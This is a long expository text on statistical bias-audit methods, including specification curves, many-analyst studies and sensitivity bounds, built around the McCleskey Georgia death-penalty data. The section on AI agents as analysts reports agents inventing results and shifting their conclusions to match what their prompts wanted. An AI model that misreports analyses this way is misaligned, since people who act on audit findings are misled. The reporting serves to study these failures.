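log-likelihood − λ × (sum of the squared covariate coefficients)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits, and λ sets how heavily large coefficients are penalized. Analysts usually choose λ by testing predictions on cases held out from the fitting. The penalty makes the estimates less variable, so a model can include many weak covariates. In a bias audit, it should not apply to the group coefficient, because shrinking that coefficient would shrink the estimated disparity. Shrinking the covariates' coefficients also leaves some of their confounding in place, which can distort the group coefficient. The usual formulas for p-values no longer hold with the penalty.

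### Keeping only the significant covariates

Forrester objected to Baldus's reduced lists, saying he knew of no statistical convention for dropping covariates because they fail a significance test. The practice loses rare but important facts, and it also applies the wrong test. The bias from dropping a covariate depends on its effect on sentencing multiplied by the difference in its average between the groups, whereas significance depends on how precisely the data measure that effect.

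Small omissions can add up. Suppose an analyst drops 20 covariates, each of which raises the chance of a death sentence by 1.5 percentage points and is 10 percentage points more common in white-victim cases, with the other covariates held constant. Each omission adds 0.15 points to the estimated race-of-victim effect, but together they add 3 points, half the size of the 6-point estimate. Each of the 20 covariates might be statistically insignificant on its own.

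Selection also makes the results look too certain, because the usual p-value is calculated as if the analyst had chosen the final list of controls before seeing the data. In the Charging and Sentencing Study, shortening the list lowered the race-of-victim estimate for prosecutors only from 21 points to 18, but the p-value fell from .06 to .0001. Some of that gain in precision is real, since the shorter model has fewer coefficients to estimate. The rest comes from ignoring the selection, and the p-value alone doesn't show how much of the gain that accounts for.

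Another popular rule keeps a covariate only if adding it changes the group estimate by at least 10%. In logistic regression, this rule can select a covariate like the hiring certificate, which confounds nothing, and reject a real confounder if noncollapsibility offsets the change it would otherwise cause in the estimate. Schuster and colleagues advise choosing covariates from knowledge of the subject instead. If the list must still be shortened, an analyst can identify the covariates that predict the outcome and those that differ between the groups, then keep every covariate in either set. This protects against dropping a covariate that seems to predict death sentences only weakly but is much more common in white-victim cases.

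## Running every defensible specification

The Georgia exhibits contain so many regressions because Baldus wanted to check their results against one another, an approach that Stroup and colleagues report he called "triangulation". He reasoned that he could be confident a racial disparity was a real feature of Georgia's system if it persisted across different statistical techniques, measures and decision points, but that it might be an artefact of the assumptions if it appeared under only one narrow set of them.

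Woodworth also varied the method of estimation. For five models, he estimated the racial effects in up to seven ways: weighted and unweighted linear regression, weighted and unweighted logistic regression, a version with interactions, a version without the most influential cases, and a "worst case" version that filled in unknown facts in ways that would justify the sentence. In most runs, the race-of-victim effect was between two and three standard errors from zero.

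Baldus tried other ways of handling missing data. The coders had marked an average of 33 facts per case as unknown, and he had treated those facts as absent because he reasoned that a prosecutor or jury cannot act on something nobody knows. That approach gave a race-of-victim effect of 7 percentage points, with the statutory circumstances and prior record held constant. The effect rose to 9 points when he dropped every case with missing values and fell to 5 when he recoded the unknown facts in the state's favour. He also found almost the same disparities in 1978–79 as in 1974–75, and found disparities in both urban and rural areas.

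Forrester thought this agreement was worth little. Many of the tests showed no effect of the defendant's race, an insignificant effect, or one that disadvantaged white defendants, and even the race-of-victim effect was not significant in every analysis. He also objected to the triangulation metaphor, because triangulation requires accurate bearings and, in his view, none of Baldus's models included enough information to predict who would be sentenced to death.

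Forrester also found gaps in Woodworth's checks. The worst-case coding cut the racial coefficients by as much as 25%, but Woodworth reported no standard errors under that coding for the two largest of the five models, and no coefficient for the largest. The missing results mattered because those two models controlled for the most variables.

The two men were arguing about different errors. Agreement between models is good evidence against an error that would vary from one model to the next, such as a poor choice between linear and logistic regression, but it is no evidence against an error they all share. If the parole files omitted something that made white-victim killings worse, every regression on those files would be wrong in the same direction, and running more of them would not correct the error.

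Auditors can also easily mistake related estimates for independent ones. Woodworth described his three estimates of the gap at McCleskey's level of seriousness as an "almost complete convergence", but two of them came from the same 39-variable model, and all three used data on the same homicides.

But Forrester's reply proves less than he supposed. The disagreements he listed mostly concern the defendant's race, which Baldus called a marginal factor. Forrester judged whether a model was adequate by its R-squared, which doesn't show whether the coefficient on race is biased. A better complaint would have been that Baldus chose which models to present. With 230 covariates there are 2²³⁰ possible sets of controls, and the table in Forrester's opinion has 15 estimates.

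### From extreme bounds to specification curves

In 1983, the year of the McCleskey hearing, the economist Edward Leamer published *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, in which he complained that researchers ran many regressions and reported the ones they liked. His main example was whether executions deter murder. The answer depended on which variables an analyst was willing to treat as doubtful, and most of the starting positions he tried on that question allowed estimates on both sides of zero.

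Leamer's remedy was extreme bounds analysis. In the form that economists usually apply, the analyst puts some covariates in every model, treats the rest as optional, and runs the regression with many combinations of the optional ones. Two figures summarise the results:

lower bound = the smallest value of (estimate − 2 × standard error)

upper bound = the largest value of (estimate + 2 × standard error)

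A finding is robust if both bounds have the same sign and fragile otherwise. This is a harsh test, because a single bad model among thousands can make a finding fragile.

Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed a less strict test in *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* (1997). For each regression, he calculated the share of the estimate's sampling distribution that lay on one side of zero. He then averaged these shares, giving more weight to models that fitted better, and accepted a variable if the average reached 95%. He tested 59 possible influences on economic growth in 30,856 regressions each, and 22 of them passed. An earlier study using extreme bounds had found almost all such influences fragile.

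Epidemiologists took up the problem later. Chirag Patel, Belinda Burford and John Ioannidis (2015) measured how much an estimate changes with the choice of control variables, which Ioannidis had earlier named the "vibration of effects". They related each of 417 variables from a US health survey to the risk of death, using every combination of 13 control variables, or 8,192 models per variable. For 31% of the 417 variables, including one form of vitamin E, estimates near the top of the range suggested a higher risk of death and estimates near the bottom suggested a lower one.

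These methods vary the covariates, but analysts make many decisions before they run a regression. Sara Steegen and colleagues (2016) therefore proposed multiverse analysis, in which the researcher processes the raw data in every reasonable way and reports the result for each version. The versions might, for instance, use different rules for excluding people or grouping answers.

Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed specification curve analysis, which puts all these choices into one chart. The upper half shows the estimates in order of size, and marks in the lower half show the choices behind each one. If the marks for one covariate cluster under the smallest estimates, a reader can see that controlling for it shrinks the gap.

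They added a joint test, because estimates from the same data are not independent. Ten significant results out of 16 may amount to little more than one result counted ten times. For data from outside an experiment, the test works like this:

1. For each specification, subtract the estimated group effect from the outcomes, so that the altered data contain no gap.
2. Draw a random sample of the altered cases, with replacement, and run every specification on it.
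3. Record the median estimate, or the number of significant results in the expected direction.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and count how often the altered data produce a result at least as strong as the real one.

A small share means that chance is a poor explanation for the whole set of results, but it doesn't mean that the system discriminates. Results biased by a factor missing from every specification would still pass the test easily. The test therefore addresses the worry about cherry-picking but not Forrester's worry about shared errors.

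### Sixteen versions of one audit

Suppose an employer's AI system recommends men for promotion 12 percentage points more often than women. The auditor can include or leave out each of four covariates: years of experience, a skills test, a degree and a supervisor's rating. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models.

The auditor lists the choices, excludes the indefensible combinations, runs the rest, and finds out which choice changes the estimate. The exclusions should be made before anyone sees a result. The table shows all 16 gaps in percentage points, including those from the excluded combinations, so that readers can see how the exclusions affect the results.

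| | Neither experience nor rating | Experience | Rating | Experience and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test nor degree | 12 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Skills test | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Degree | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Skills test and degree | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

If every estimate has a standard error of 2 points, a gap above about 4 points is statistically significant. Ten of the 16 gaps are significant, the median is 6 points, and none favours women. Leamer's bounds run from −4 to 16 points, which makes the finding fragile because the range includes zero. Sala-i-Martin's unweighted average is about 91%, just short of his threshold.

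To see which covariate changes the gap most, the auditor can compare the eight pairs of models that differ only in whether they include a given covariate. Adding the rating lowers the gap by 6 points in every pair. The skills test lowers it by 3 points on average, the degree by 2 and experience by 1. The test lowers the gap by 4 points when the model omits the degree but only 2 when the model includes it, because the two covariates overlap.

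The rating therefore decides the audit. All eight models without it show a significant gap, and only two of the eight with it do.

Now suppose the auditor had concluded in advance that the test measures a skill the job requires, and that the rating is tainted because the supervisors are accused of bias. Four models would remain, with gaps of 8, 7, 7 and 6 points, and Leamer's bounds would run from 2 to 12. An auditor who required both the test and the rating would get gaps of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The two auditors agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a supervisor's rating can justify a promotion. The grid at least shows that this is the question to argue about, rather than experience or degrees.

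Twenty optional covariates would give just over a million models, so the auditor might have to run a random sample of the permitted ones, which is still better than running whichever ones come to mind.

### Twenty-nine teams and the red cards

A grid contains only the choices that its designer thought of. Giving the same data to many analysts and letting each choose how to analyze it can also show how far results vary. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) used this method to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin, a question close to that of a bias audit.

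A sports statistics company supplied records on 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and on the 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers. The file listed the number of matches and cards for each of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. The analysts could also use each player's position, height, weight, age, club and league, and each referee's country.

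Sixty-one analysts in 29 teams submitted final results. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect against darker-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates.

Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences. The teams' ratings of one another's work didn't explain them either. This suggests that hiring a better-qualified or more neutral expert won't solve the problem in audits.

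Some of the variation was avoidable, though. The dataset recorded each player's club and league at the time of data collection, but the cards came from his whole career. An analysis team that controlled for club could therefore attribute a card to a player's current club when he had received it years earlier at another. A covariate like this is a good candidate for removal, even though it looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't read how the data were put together.

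Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and argued that results varied because the question was so loosely worded that the teams were estimating different things. In their view, a precise question brought the results into a narrow range. Whether to control for a player's position, for example, depends on the question. If clubs use dark-skinned players more often in defence, and defenders commit more serious fouls, then position is a mediator. Controlling for it is right if the question is how referees treat players in the same role, but wrong if the question is who gets sent off. An auditor should settle the question before listing specifications, because estimates of different quantities don't belong on the same curve.

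### Fairness hacking

Developers of machine learning systems face the same choices when they test their own products. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applies multiverse analysis to this problem. It lists the implicit decisions in designing and evaluating a model, then measures how they affect the model's fairness scores. Its case study is a system that predicts whether people have public health coverage.

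If a design decision improves a system's fairness score, the system may treat people better, but evaluation decisions don't change the system. Simson and colleagues found that evaluation decisions alone could give one model vastly different fairness scores, and they warn that someone could "hack" the score to make a discriminatory model look fair.

A developer can hide a disparity by merging groups, which takes no advanced statistics. Suppose a model approves 60% of white applicants, 65% of 300 Asian applicants and 40% of 100 black applicants. If the developer merges the Asian and black applicants into one "non-white" category, its approval rate is 58.75%, and its impact ratio against white applicants is 0.98. With separate groups, black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.62 against Asian applicants, the group with the highest approval rate. New York's hiring rule prevents this particular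 trick by prescribing the categories.

*Fairness Hacking*, by Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff, distinguishes two kinds of fairness hacking. A developer can keep one measure of fairness and change which protected attributes to test, or keep the attributes and search for a measure that the model passes. The paper suggests borrowing the safeguards that scientists use against p-hacking, the search for a specification with a p-value below 5%. These safeguards work best against the first kind. Competing measures of fairness often rest on different moral ideas, so an auditor can't resolve the disagreement by averaging them.

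A multiverse analysis exposes a hacked score by showing it alongside the results of other defensible evaluations. If a company reports an impact ratio of 0.98 and most of the other evaluations give figures near 0.65, the company has to explain its choice. But this works only if the list of evaluations is honest, and a company that draws up its own list can leave out unfavorable ones.

### AI agents as analysts

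The red card project took 20 months. AI agents that write and run their own code can now produce a comparable set of analyses in about a day, and several studies from 2026 examine the results.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three data sets, including the red card file. They fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate so the results would be comparable. Some agents received neutral instructions, some were told to expect the hypothesis to be true or false, and others were told to look for evidence in its favour. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimate.

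Among the runs that passed, the agents still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and their instructions had a large effect. Agents under the strongest orders to find support reported it more often than the most sceptical agents did, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under those orders and 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. An expert who wants a particular answer can therefore get it with little effort, using analyses that each look respectable on their own.

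Merely telling an agent what to believe had a modest effect in that study. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a stronger effect. It gave agents opposing beliefs on questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology, and they tried different specifications and often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The two studies' results may differ because of how strongly the prompts were worded. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even when a language model isn't told what to believe, its analysis can change from one run to the next under identical settings. It recommends many runs, with models from at least two providers.

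In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) looked more closely at the source of the disagreement. They had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a stock market fund. For the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between counting shares and counting dollars accounted for 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. This supports Auspurg and Brüderl's diagnosis, because the number of shares and their dollar value are different quantities, so the agents were partly answering different questions.

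In the same experiment, the agents' estimates stayed about as far apart after they reviewed one another's reports. The estimates moved much closer together after the agents read the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation, and agreement reached by copying adds no evidence beyond what was copied. The agents also explored a narrower set of methods than human teams had, and versions of Claude differed consistently in the methods they chose. For triangulation, a hundred runs of one model are therefore far from equivalent to analyses by a hundred independent experts.

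AI agents can still add choices that a human would forget to list. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 items from their agents' analyses, and about a third did not fit their fixed classification scheme. In one case, a decision missing from the scheme changed the conclusion. An auditor could first let agents analyze the data freely, then collect the decisions they make and choose which ones belong in the grid.

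Agents can also test a finished audit. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one human team from the red card study and let them make the decisions it left open. The new estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so those decisions had little effect. If the estimates had varied widely, the description would have been too vague to rely on.

### Counting bad specifications as equal to good ones

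The main objection to all these methods is that a result isn't correct just because most specifications agree on it. If one model controls for the right variables and 15 do not, its result is more credible than theirs, even if all 15 agree. Forrester reasoned this way when he treated the 230-covariate model as the most reliable of Baldus's models and gave the smaller ones little weight.

The promotion audit shows how arbitrary a count of models can be. Suppose the employer also has a rating from a second supervisor whose opinions are much the same as the first's, so that adding either rating, or both, lowers the gap by 6 points. There are now 32 models, 24 of which include at least one rating. The share with a significant gap falls from 63% to 44%, although the auditor has learned nothing new about the system. By adding more near-copies, an employer could push that share down towards 25%,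 the share among models that include a rating.

Sala-i-Martin's weights don't solve this. They are larger for models that fit the data well, and a tainted rating may predict promotions better than anything else in the file. Models that control for the rating would then get more weight, even though the rating reflects the bias under investigation.

The usual defence is to strike out unsuitable specifications in the second step. Simonsohn and colleagues ask that every specification make theoretical sense, be statistically valid, and not duplicate another. These criteria would remove the second rating as a duplicate, and would also remove any model that omits an important confounder, however many variants of it someone could generate.

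Gao and Xiao built a system around these criteria and tried it on ten published studies in information systems, finance and economics. One agent listed the possible choices, and another judged their validity before anyone had seen an estimate. A third ran the specifications that passed, and a fourth checked the work. Across 1,755 estimates, the direction of the published result usually held, but its statistical significance often did not. In five of the ten studies, the authors had claimed that a result was robust, but their own data did not support the claim. Running the system cost tens of dollars per study.

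This shows that strict screening can make some results look fragile and others look sound, but it still requires judgement. In three of the studies, the screening agent rated the authors' main choice invalid, and the authors might well disagree. In a bias audit, the same kind of dispute would arise over a covariate like the supervisor's rating, and a screening agent has no special authority to settle it. The safest course is to put the disputed choice at the top of the report and give the range of results for each option, with no overall percentage.

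All 15 Georgia estimates in Forrester's table are positive, but three don't account for how serious the crime was, and a critic can fairly reject those. The other 12 run from 4 to 10 percentage points. They include models that Baldus built by several different rules, and the state's expert, who had the same data, offered no alternative specification in which the statewide race-of-victim effect disappeared. This evidence makes a stronger argument than the count of 15 positive estimates, though it covers only the facts recorded in the files.

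## Testing how strong an omitted factor would have to be

Katz and Woodworth disagreed about how adding more variables to Baldus's models would change the race-of-victim effect. When Katz controlled only for whether the state had indicted the defendant for murder, the effect was 7 percentage points and statistically significant. With Baldus's 230 covariates, the p-value was about .02. According to Forrester, Katz predicted that the effect would become statistically insignificant, but not vanish, in a model that predicted sentences better and included more interactions and composite variables.

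According to Stroup and colleagues, Woodworth replied that no statistically valid method could predict the effect of adding more variables. Forrester said the evidence did not allow a finding either way.

Woodworth was right about the forecast. In Katz's comparison, the estimate was 7 points with one control and 6 with 230, so the disparity hardly changed while its p-value rose. This can happen when overlapping covariates widen the margin of error. But Katz's prediction was also modest, because a small change can make a result with a p-value of .02 insignificant, and the disparity may still be there.

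Katz thought the coefficient would stay positive because race was a convenient variable for the equation, given how many of the cases had white victims. Forrester went further and wrote that if 122 of the 128 people sentenced to death had been right-handed, the regression would have shown discrimination against right-handed people. It would not have shown this if right-handedness were equally common among the other defendants. A regression coefficient reflects the difference between the two groups, and white victims featured in 84% of the cases that ended in a death sentence and 37% of the rest.

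McCleskey's lawyers applied the conditions for omitted-variable bias to witness credibility, which the study hardly measured. In *Petitioner's Reply Brief*, Chambers, Nabrit and colleagues (1986) argue that credibility could explain the gap only if the recorded strength of the evidence did not reflect credibility and jurors had nonracial reasons to find witnesses more credible in white-victim cases. They add that Katz, who had spent more than 1,000 hours on the data, admitted he had no idea whether more variables would make a difference.

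Several social scientists argued in *Motions to File Amicus Briefs in Support of Petitioner Warren McCleskey* (1986) that an omitted factor would have to be powerful to explain the racial disparity, because death sentences were more than twice as common in white-victim cases as in comparable black-victim cases. They thought it "extremely unlikely" that Baldus had overlooked a factor strong enough to account for that difference. Epidemiologists had worked out a more precise version of this argument almost 30 years earlier.

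### Cornfield's condition

In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that a hidden trait could explain this whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

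Suppose the trait multiplies risk by k, and that p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the two groups that have it. If the groups differ in no other way, the risk ratio between them is:

risk ratio = (1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

However large k becomes, this ratio never exceeds p₁/p₀. It never exceeds k either. The hidden trait must therefore satisfy both conditions:

p₁ / p₀ ≥ observed risk ratio, and k ≥ observed risk ratio

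In Georgia, the 230-covariate model implied death sentence rates of 11% in white-victim cases and 5% in comparable black-victim cases, a risk ratio of 2.2. To explain this whole disparity, an omitted factor would have to be at least 2.2 times as common in white-victim cases as in black-victim cases, and make a death sentence at least 2.2 times as likely, both after adjusting for the 230 covariates.

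A factor can meet both minimums and still be too weak to produce a ratio of 2.2. If 60% of white-victim cases and 20% of black-victim cases had the factor, it would have to multiply the risk by 8.5 to produce that ratio. The basic version of the test also assumes a single yes-or-no factor with the same proportional effect in both groups. An opponent who suspects ten small omissions would need to combine them into one composite factor before applying the test.

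### Rosenbaum bounds

Paul Rosenbaum's method, developed in the 1980s, starts from pairs of cases that match on the recorded covariates. Without hidden differences, either member of a pair would be equally likely to be the one from group A. Rosenbaum lets an unmeasured factor upset this balance, but only up to a limit called gamma (Γ). If πᵢ and πⱼ are the two cases' probabilities of belonging to group A, the assumption is:

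1/Γ ≤ [πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] ÷ [πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ)] ≤ Γ

For a yes-or-no outcome, only the pairs whose members had different outcomes matter. If group has no effect on the outcome, the chance that the favoured member of such a pair comes from group A is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The analyst raises Γ until the worst-case p-value rises above 5%.

Rosenbaum applied this to a study of 36,975 pairs, each with a heavy smoker and a similar nonsmoker. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. The worst-case p-value was about .03 at a Γ of 5 and about .10 at a Γ of 6. A hidden trait would have to multiply the odds of being a smoker more than fivefold to make the result statistically insignificant.

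Audits rarely give such robust results. Suppose an auditor matches loan applicants and finds 100 pairs in which the lender approved only one applicant, and that applicant was from group A in 70 of them. The result becomes insignificant at a Γ of about 1.6. Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber later showed how to split Γ into two parts. In this example, a hidden factor could make the result insignificant if it multiplied both the odds of belonging to group A and the odds of being the approved member of a pair by about 2.8.

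The main complaint about the method is that it is too pessimistic. Unless the analyst splits Γ in this way, the bound allows for a hidden factor that predicts the outcome almost perfectly, which real factors seldom do. The method also requires matched cases, but the main Georgia estimates came from regressions.

### The E-value

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. It extends Cornfield's reasoning to omitted factors of any kind, including a composite of several. Let a be the largest ratio by which the factor's frequency differs between the groups, and b the largest ratio by which it changes the risk, both after adjusting for the covariates. The factor can then account for a risk ratio of at most:

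ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength needed if a and b are equal. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

An odds ratio can go straight into the formula if the outcome is rare, which VanderWeele and Ding define as below about 15%. For a common outcome, they first take the square root of the odds ratio, which approximates the risk ratio. The table applies the formula to Georgia as an illustration, since neither side at the hearing could have used it.

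| Georgia estimate | Risk ratio used | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 4.3, outcome treated as rare | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| Odds ratio of 4.3, outcome treated as common | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Adjusted statewide rates, 11% and 5% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Observed rates in middling cases, 34.4% and 14.4% | 2.4 | 4.2 |

The 8.1 is appropriate only where death sentences were rare among the similar cases being compared, so the rate of about 5% among all defendants doesn't justify reporting it. They were rare among the milder cases, but those cases showed almost no disparity to explain. Death sentences were common where the disparity appeared, so 3.6 is the better figure there. The last two rows support it without relying on an odds ratio.

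An omitted factor could explain the disparity if it was about 3.6 times as common in white-victim cases and multiplied the risk of a death sentence by 3.6. If it was only 2.5 times as common, it would have to multiply the risk by about 7.

VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. In the 354 cases that Baldus selected after the hearing, the 39-covariate model had an odds ratio of 4.0, with a lower confidence limit of about 1.1. The E-value for that limit is only about 1.3, so a weak omitted factor could have made the result statistically insignificant, as Katz predicted, even if most of the estimated effect remained.

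John Ioannidis and colleagues criticised the E-value in 2019 because it is only a transformation of the estimate. It doesn't show which factors researchers omitted or how strong those factors are likely to be, so two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value even if one measured every important covariate and the other measured none. This is a good reason not to treat any particular value as a pass mark, since an E-value of 3.6 means little until someone compares it with real features of murder cases.

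### Oster's coefficient stability

Economists often argue that an estimate is trustworthy because it barely moves when they add controls. Emily Oster showed in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* (2019) that this is unconvincing if the controls explain little of the outcome. Adding a useless covariate leaves any estimate stable. Her method therefore scales the movement in the coefficient by the movement in R-squared:

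corrected estimate ≈ β − δ × (β₀ − β) × (Rmax − R) / (R − R₀)

Here β₀ and R₀ are the estimate and R-squared before adding the controls, and β and R are the same figures afterwards. Rmax is the R-squared of a hypothetical model that also includes all the omitted factors. Delta (δ) measures how strongly the omitted factors are related to group, relative to the included ones. Analysts usually set it to 1.

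Oster suggested setting Rmax to 1.3 times the observed R-squared. She applied the method to published randomised experiments, whose results should survive it, and chose 1.3 because about 90% of the results did at that value.

For Georgia, β₀ is 10 percentage points and β is 6. The published counts imply that the victim's race alone gives an R-squared of about 0.05. Forrester put the 230-variable model's R-squared at between 0.46 and 0.48. If we use 0.47 for the model's R-squared and set Rmax at 1.3 times that, the corrected race-of-victim effect is about 4.7 points. With an Rmax of 1, it is about 1 point.

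This result changes when we use the ordinary R-squared, as Oster's formula requires. Forrester reported the adjusted R-squared, which is reduced to allow for the number of covariates. With 230 covariates and 1,066 cases, an adjusted R-squared of .47 corresponds to an ordinary one of about .58. Correcting the starting estimate changes the result more. The effect with the defendant's race held constant, 17 points, is a better baseline than 10.

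| Starting estimate | R-squared with 230 covariates | Rmax 1.3 times as large | Rmax of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | .47 (adjusted) | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 points | .58 (ordinary) | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 17 points | .47 (adjusted) | 2.2 | −8.4 |
| 17 points | .58 (ordinary) | 2.3 | −2.8 |

With the usual choice of Rmax, the effect stays positive in every row, but using the more suitable starting point of 17 halves it. With an Rmax of 1, the effect can become negative. An analyst who published only the 4.7 would make the Georgia result look more robust than it is.

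An Rmax of 1 is too severe, however, because it assumes that a complete model could predict every sentence perfectly. Suppose a tenth of defendants each faced a 50% risk of a death sentence and the rest faced none. Even a model that assigned every defendant the correct risk would have an R-squared of only about .47, because it could not predict which members of the high-risk group would be sentenced to death. *Briefs for Cross Appellant McCleskey* (1984), filed by McCleskey's lawyers on appeal, argues that R-squared understates how well a model fits yes-or-no outcomes. Forrester read an R-squared below .5 as showing that the model failed to predict half of the cases, but R-squared does not measure the share of cases predicted correctly.

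The data cannot confirm that δ is 1. Baldus tried to record the most important facts first, which suggests that the omitted ones were weaker, but juries also saw things that no file contained. Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier have shown that omitted variables can sometimes reverse an estimate's sign more easily than they can bring the estimate to exactly zero. Finding that only a large δ would bring it to zero therefore doesn't establish that its sign is right.

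### The robustness value

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020) avoids having to guess at a complete model. They describe an omitted factor by two shares. The first, R²ᵧ, is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the factor explains, after accounting for group and the covariates. The second, R²ɢ, is the share of the remaining variation in group membership that it explains, after accounting for the covariates. In a linear regression, leaving the factor out biases the group coefficient by:

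bias = standard error × √( df × R²ᵧ × R²ɢ / (1 − R²ɢ) )

The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of cases minus the number of coefficients. The robustness value is the size that both shares must reach, if they are equal, to reduce the estimate to zero:

robustness value = ½ × ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ), where f = |t| / √df

In the 230-variable model, a p-value of .02 implies a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 2.33, and 1,066 cases leave about 833 degrees of freedom. Dividing the t-value by the square root of the degrees of freedom gives an f of 0.081, which corresponds to a robustness value of about 8%. An omitted factor that explained about 8% of the remaining variation in both the victim's race and sentencing would reduce the estimated race-of-victim effect to zero.

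A much weaker factor could make the disparity statistically insignificant without eliminating it. By the same method, a factor that explained about 1.3% of each would raise the p-value to 5%. Katz's prediction was therefore easy to satisfy. An omitted factor would have to be about six times as strong on this scale to account for the disparity itself.

These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the Georgia sample as an ordinary random sample, although Baldus and Woodworth weighted it, and because a linear model fits rare outcomes imperfectly. The robustness value also does not account for problems other than omitted variables, such as a badly coded outcome.

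The measure is especially useful with the large logs of AI systems. An audit of a million automated decisions might also find a gap with a p-value of .02, but its robustness value would be only about 0.2%. With so much data, an auditor can detect a tiny gap with confidence but not rule out that a very weak omitted factor caused it.

### What a measured covariate could explain

Cinelli and Hazlett recommend comparing such thresholds with covariates already in the data. To explain 8% of the remaining variation in sentences, a factor would need a t-value of about 8.4 in a regression that already had 230 covariates, compared with 2.33 for the victim's race.

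In the linear estimates, according to Stroup and colleagues, a white victim affected sentencing about as much as a prior record of murder, armed robbery or rape, or as having been the prime mover in planning the killing. The bias from omitting a factor is its effect times the difference in its frequency between white-victim and black-victim cases. An omitted factor no stronger than that prior record could therefore explain the whole disparity only if it was present in every white-victim case and absent from every black-victim case.

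Some factors had larger effects. Forrester reports that, with the other statutory circumstances held constant, killing to avoid arrest raised the chance of a death sentence by 21 percentage points, and killing during another serious felony raised it by 12. To explain a 6-point disparity, an omitted factor would have to be 29 points more common in white-victim cases if its effect were as large as the first, or 50 points more common if its effect were as large as the second. These differences would have to remain after adjusting for the other covariates.

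The felony variable shows that such a strong factor can exist. Of the 128 death sentences, 105 were for killings during another serious felony, and about one in five of those killings led to a death sentence. The rate for all other cases works out at just over 1%. Controlling for the felony variable alone cut the race-of-victim effect from 17 percentage points to 9, and moving to the 230-covariate model cut it to 6. An omitted factor would have to remove all 6 of those points to eliminate the effect, which is twice as much as the other covariates removed together.

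Baldus is unlikely to have missed a recordable fact of that importance with such a long questionnaire, especially since the state's expert had the same data. The comparison is less reassuring about facts that are hard to record. Measured covariates cannot set an upper limit on how strong unmeasured ones could be, and the Georgia files were weakest on what witnesses said and how defendants behaved.

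### Unknown facts and unreliable records

A regression can control for a covariate in name and still miss much of its effect. Suppose a recorded measure of aggravation is the true level plus random error. If 70% of the variation in the record within each group is genuine, a linear regression removes 70% of the confounding and leaves the other 30% in the group coefficient:

confounding left over = original confounding × (1 − reliability)

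Katz tested reliability by comparing 361 cases that appeared in both of Baldus's studies. The coding differed on the number of prior felonies in 33% of cases, on whether the killing was bloody in 28%, and on whether it resembled an execution in 18%. Chambers and colleagues explain that these differences were not all errors, because coders in the first study could draw reasonable inferences from a file, while those in the second could not. Baldus rechecked the mismatches and traced about 1% to mistakes in coding or data entry. Even so, a covariate whose value depends on the coding rules is an uncertain measure of what the jury knew.

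Coders entered "U" when a file left it equally possible that a fact was present or absent. Forrester counted the entries for 1,084 cases:

| Fact | Cases coded "U" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Victim had a criminal record | 946 | 87% |
| Defendant showed remorse | 913 | 84% |
| Defendant expressed pleasure at the killing | 885 | 82% |
| Victim pleaded for life | 799 | 74% |
| Defendant planned the killing for more than five minutes | 496 | 46% |

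Baldus treated these facts as absent. That is reasonable if nobody witnessed the killing and no evidence shows whether the victim begged for mercy, but less reasonable if the facts came out at trial and the parole board's summary omitted them.

For example, in one completed questionnaire, the coder could not tell from the file whether the defendant was bragging or expressing remorse when he told four people about the murder. Forrester pointed out that the prosecution had access to those four people, so it probably knew the answer. Prosecutors thought remorse mattered. At McCleskey's own trial, the prosecutor asked the jurors whether they had seen him show any remorse, sorrow or tears.

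If visible remorse lowered the risk of a death sentence by 15 percentage points, it would need to be 40 points more common in black-victim cases to explain the 6-point disparity. No evidence suggested a difference that large, though the files could not have revealed one. Remorse would also be an awkward control because, if jurors saw remorse more readily in defendants whose victims were black, that impression would be part of the bias under study.

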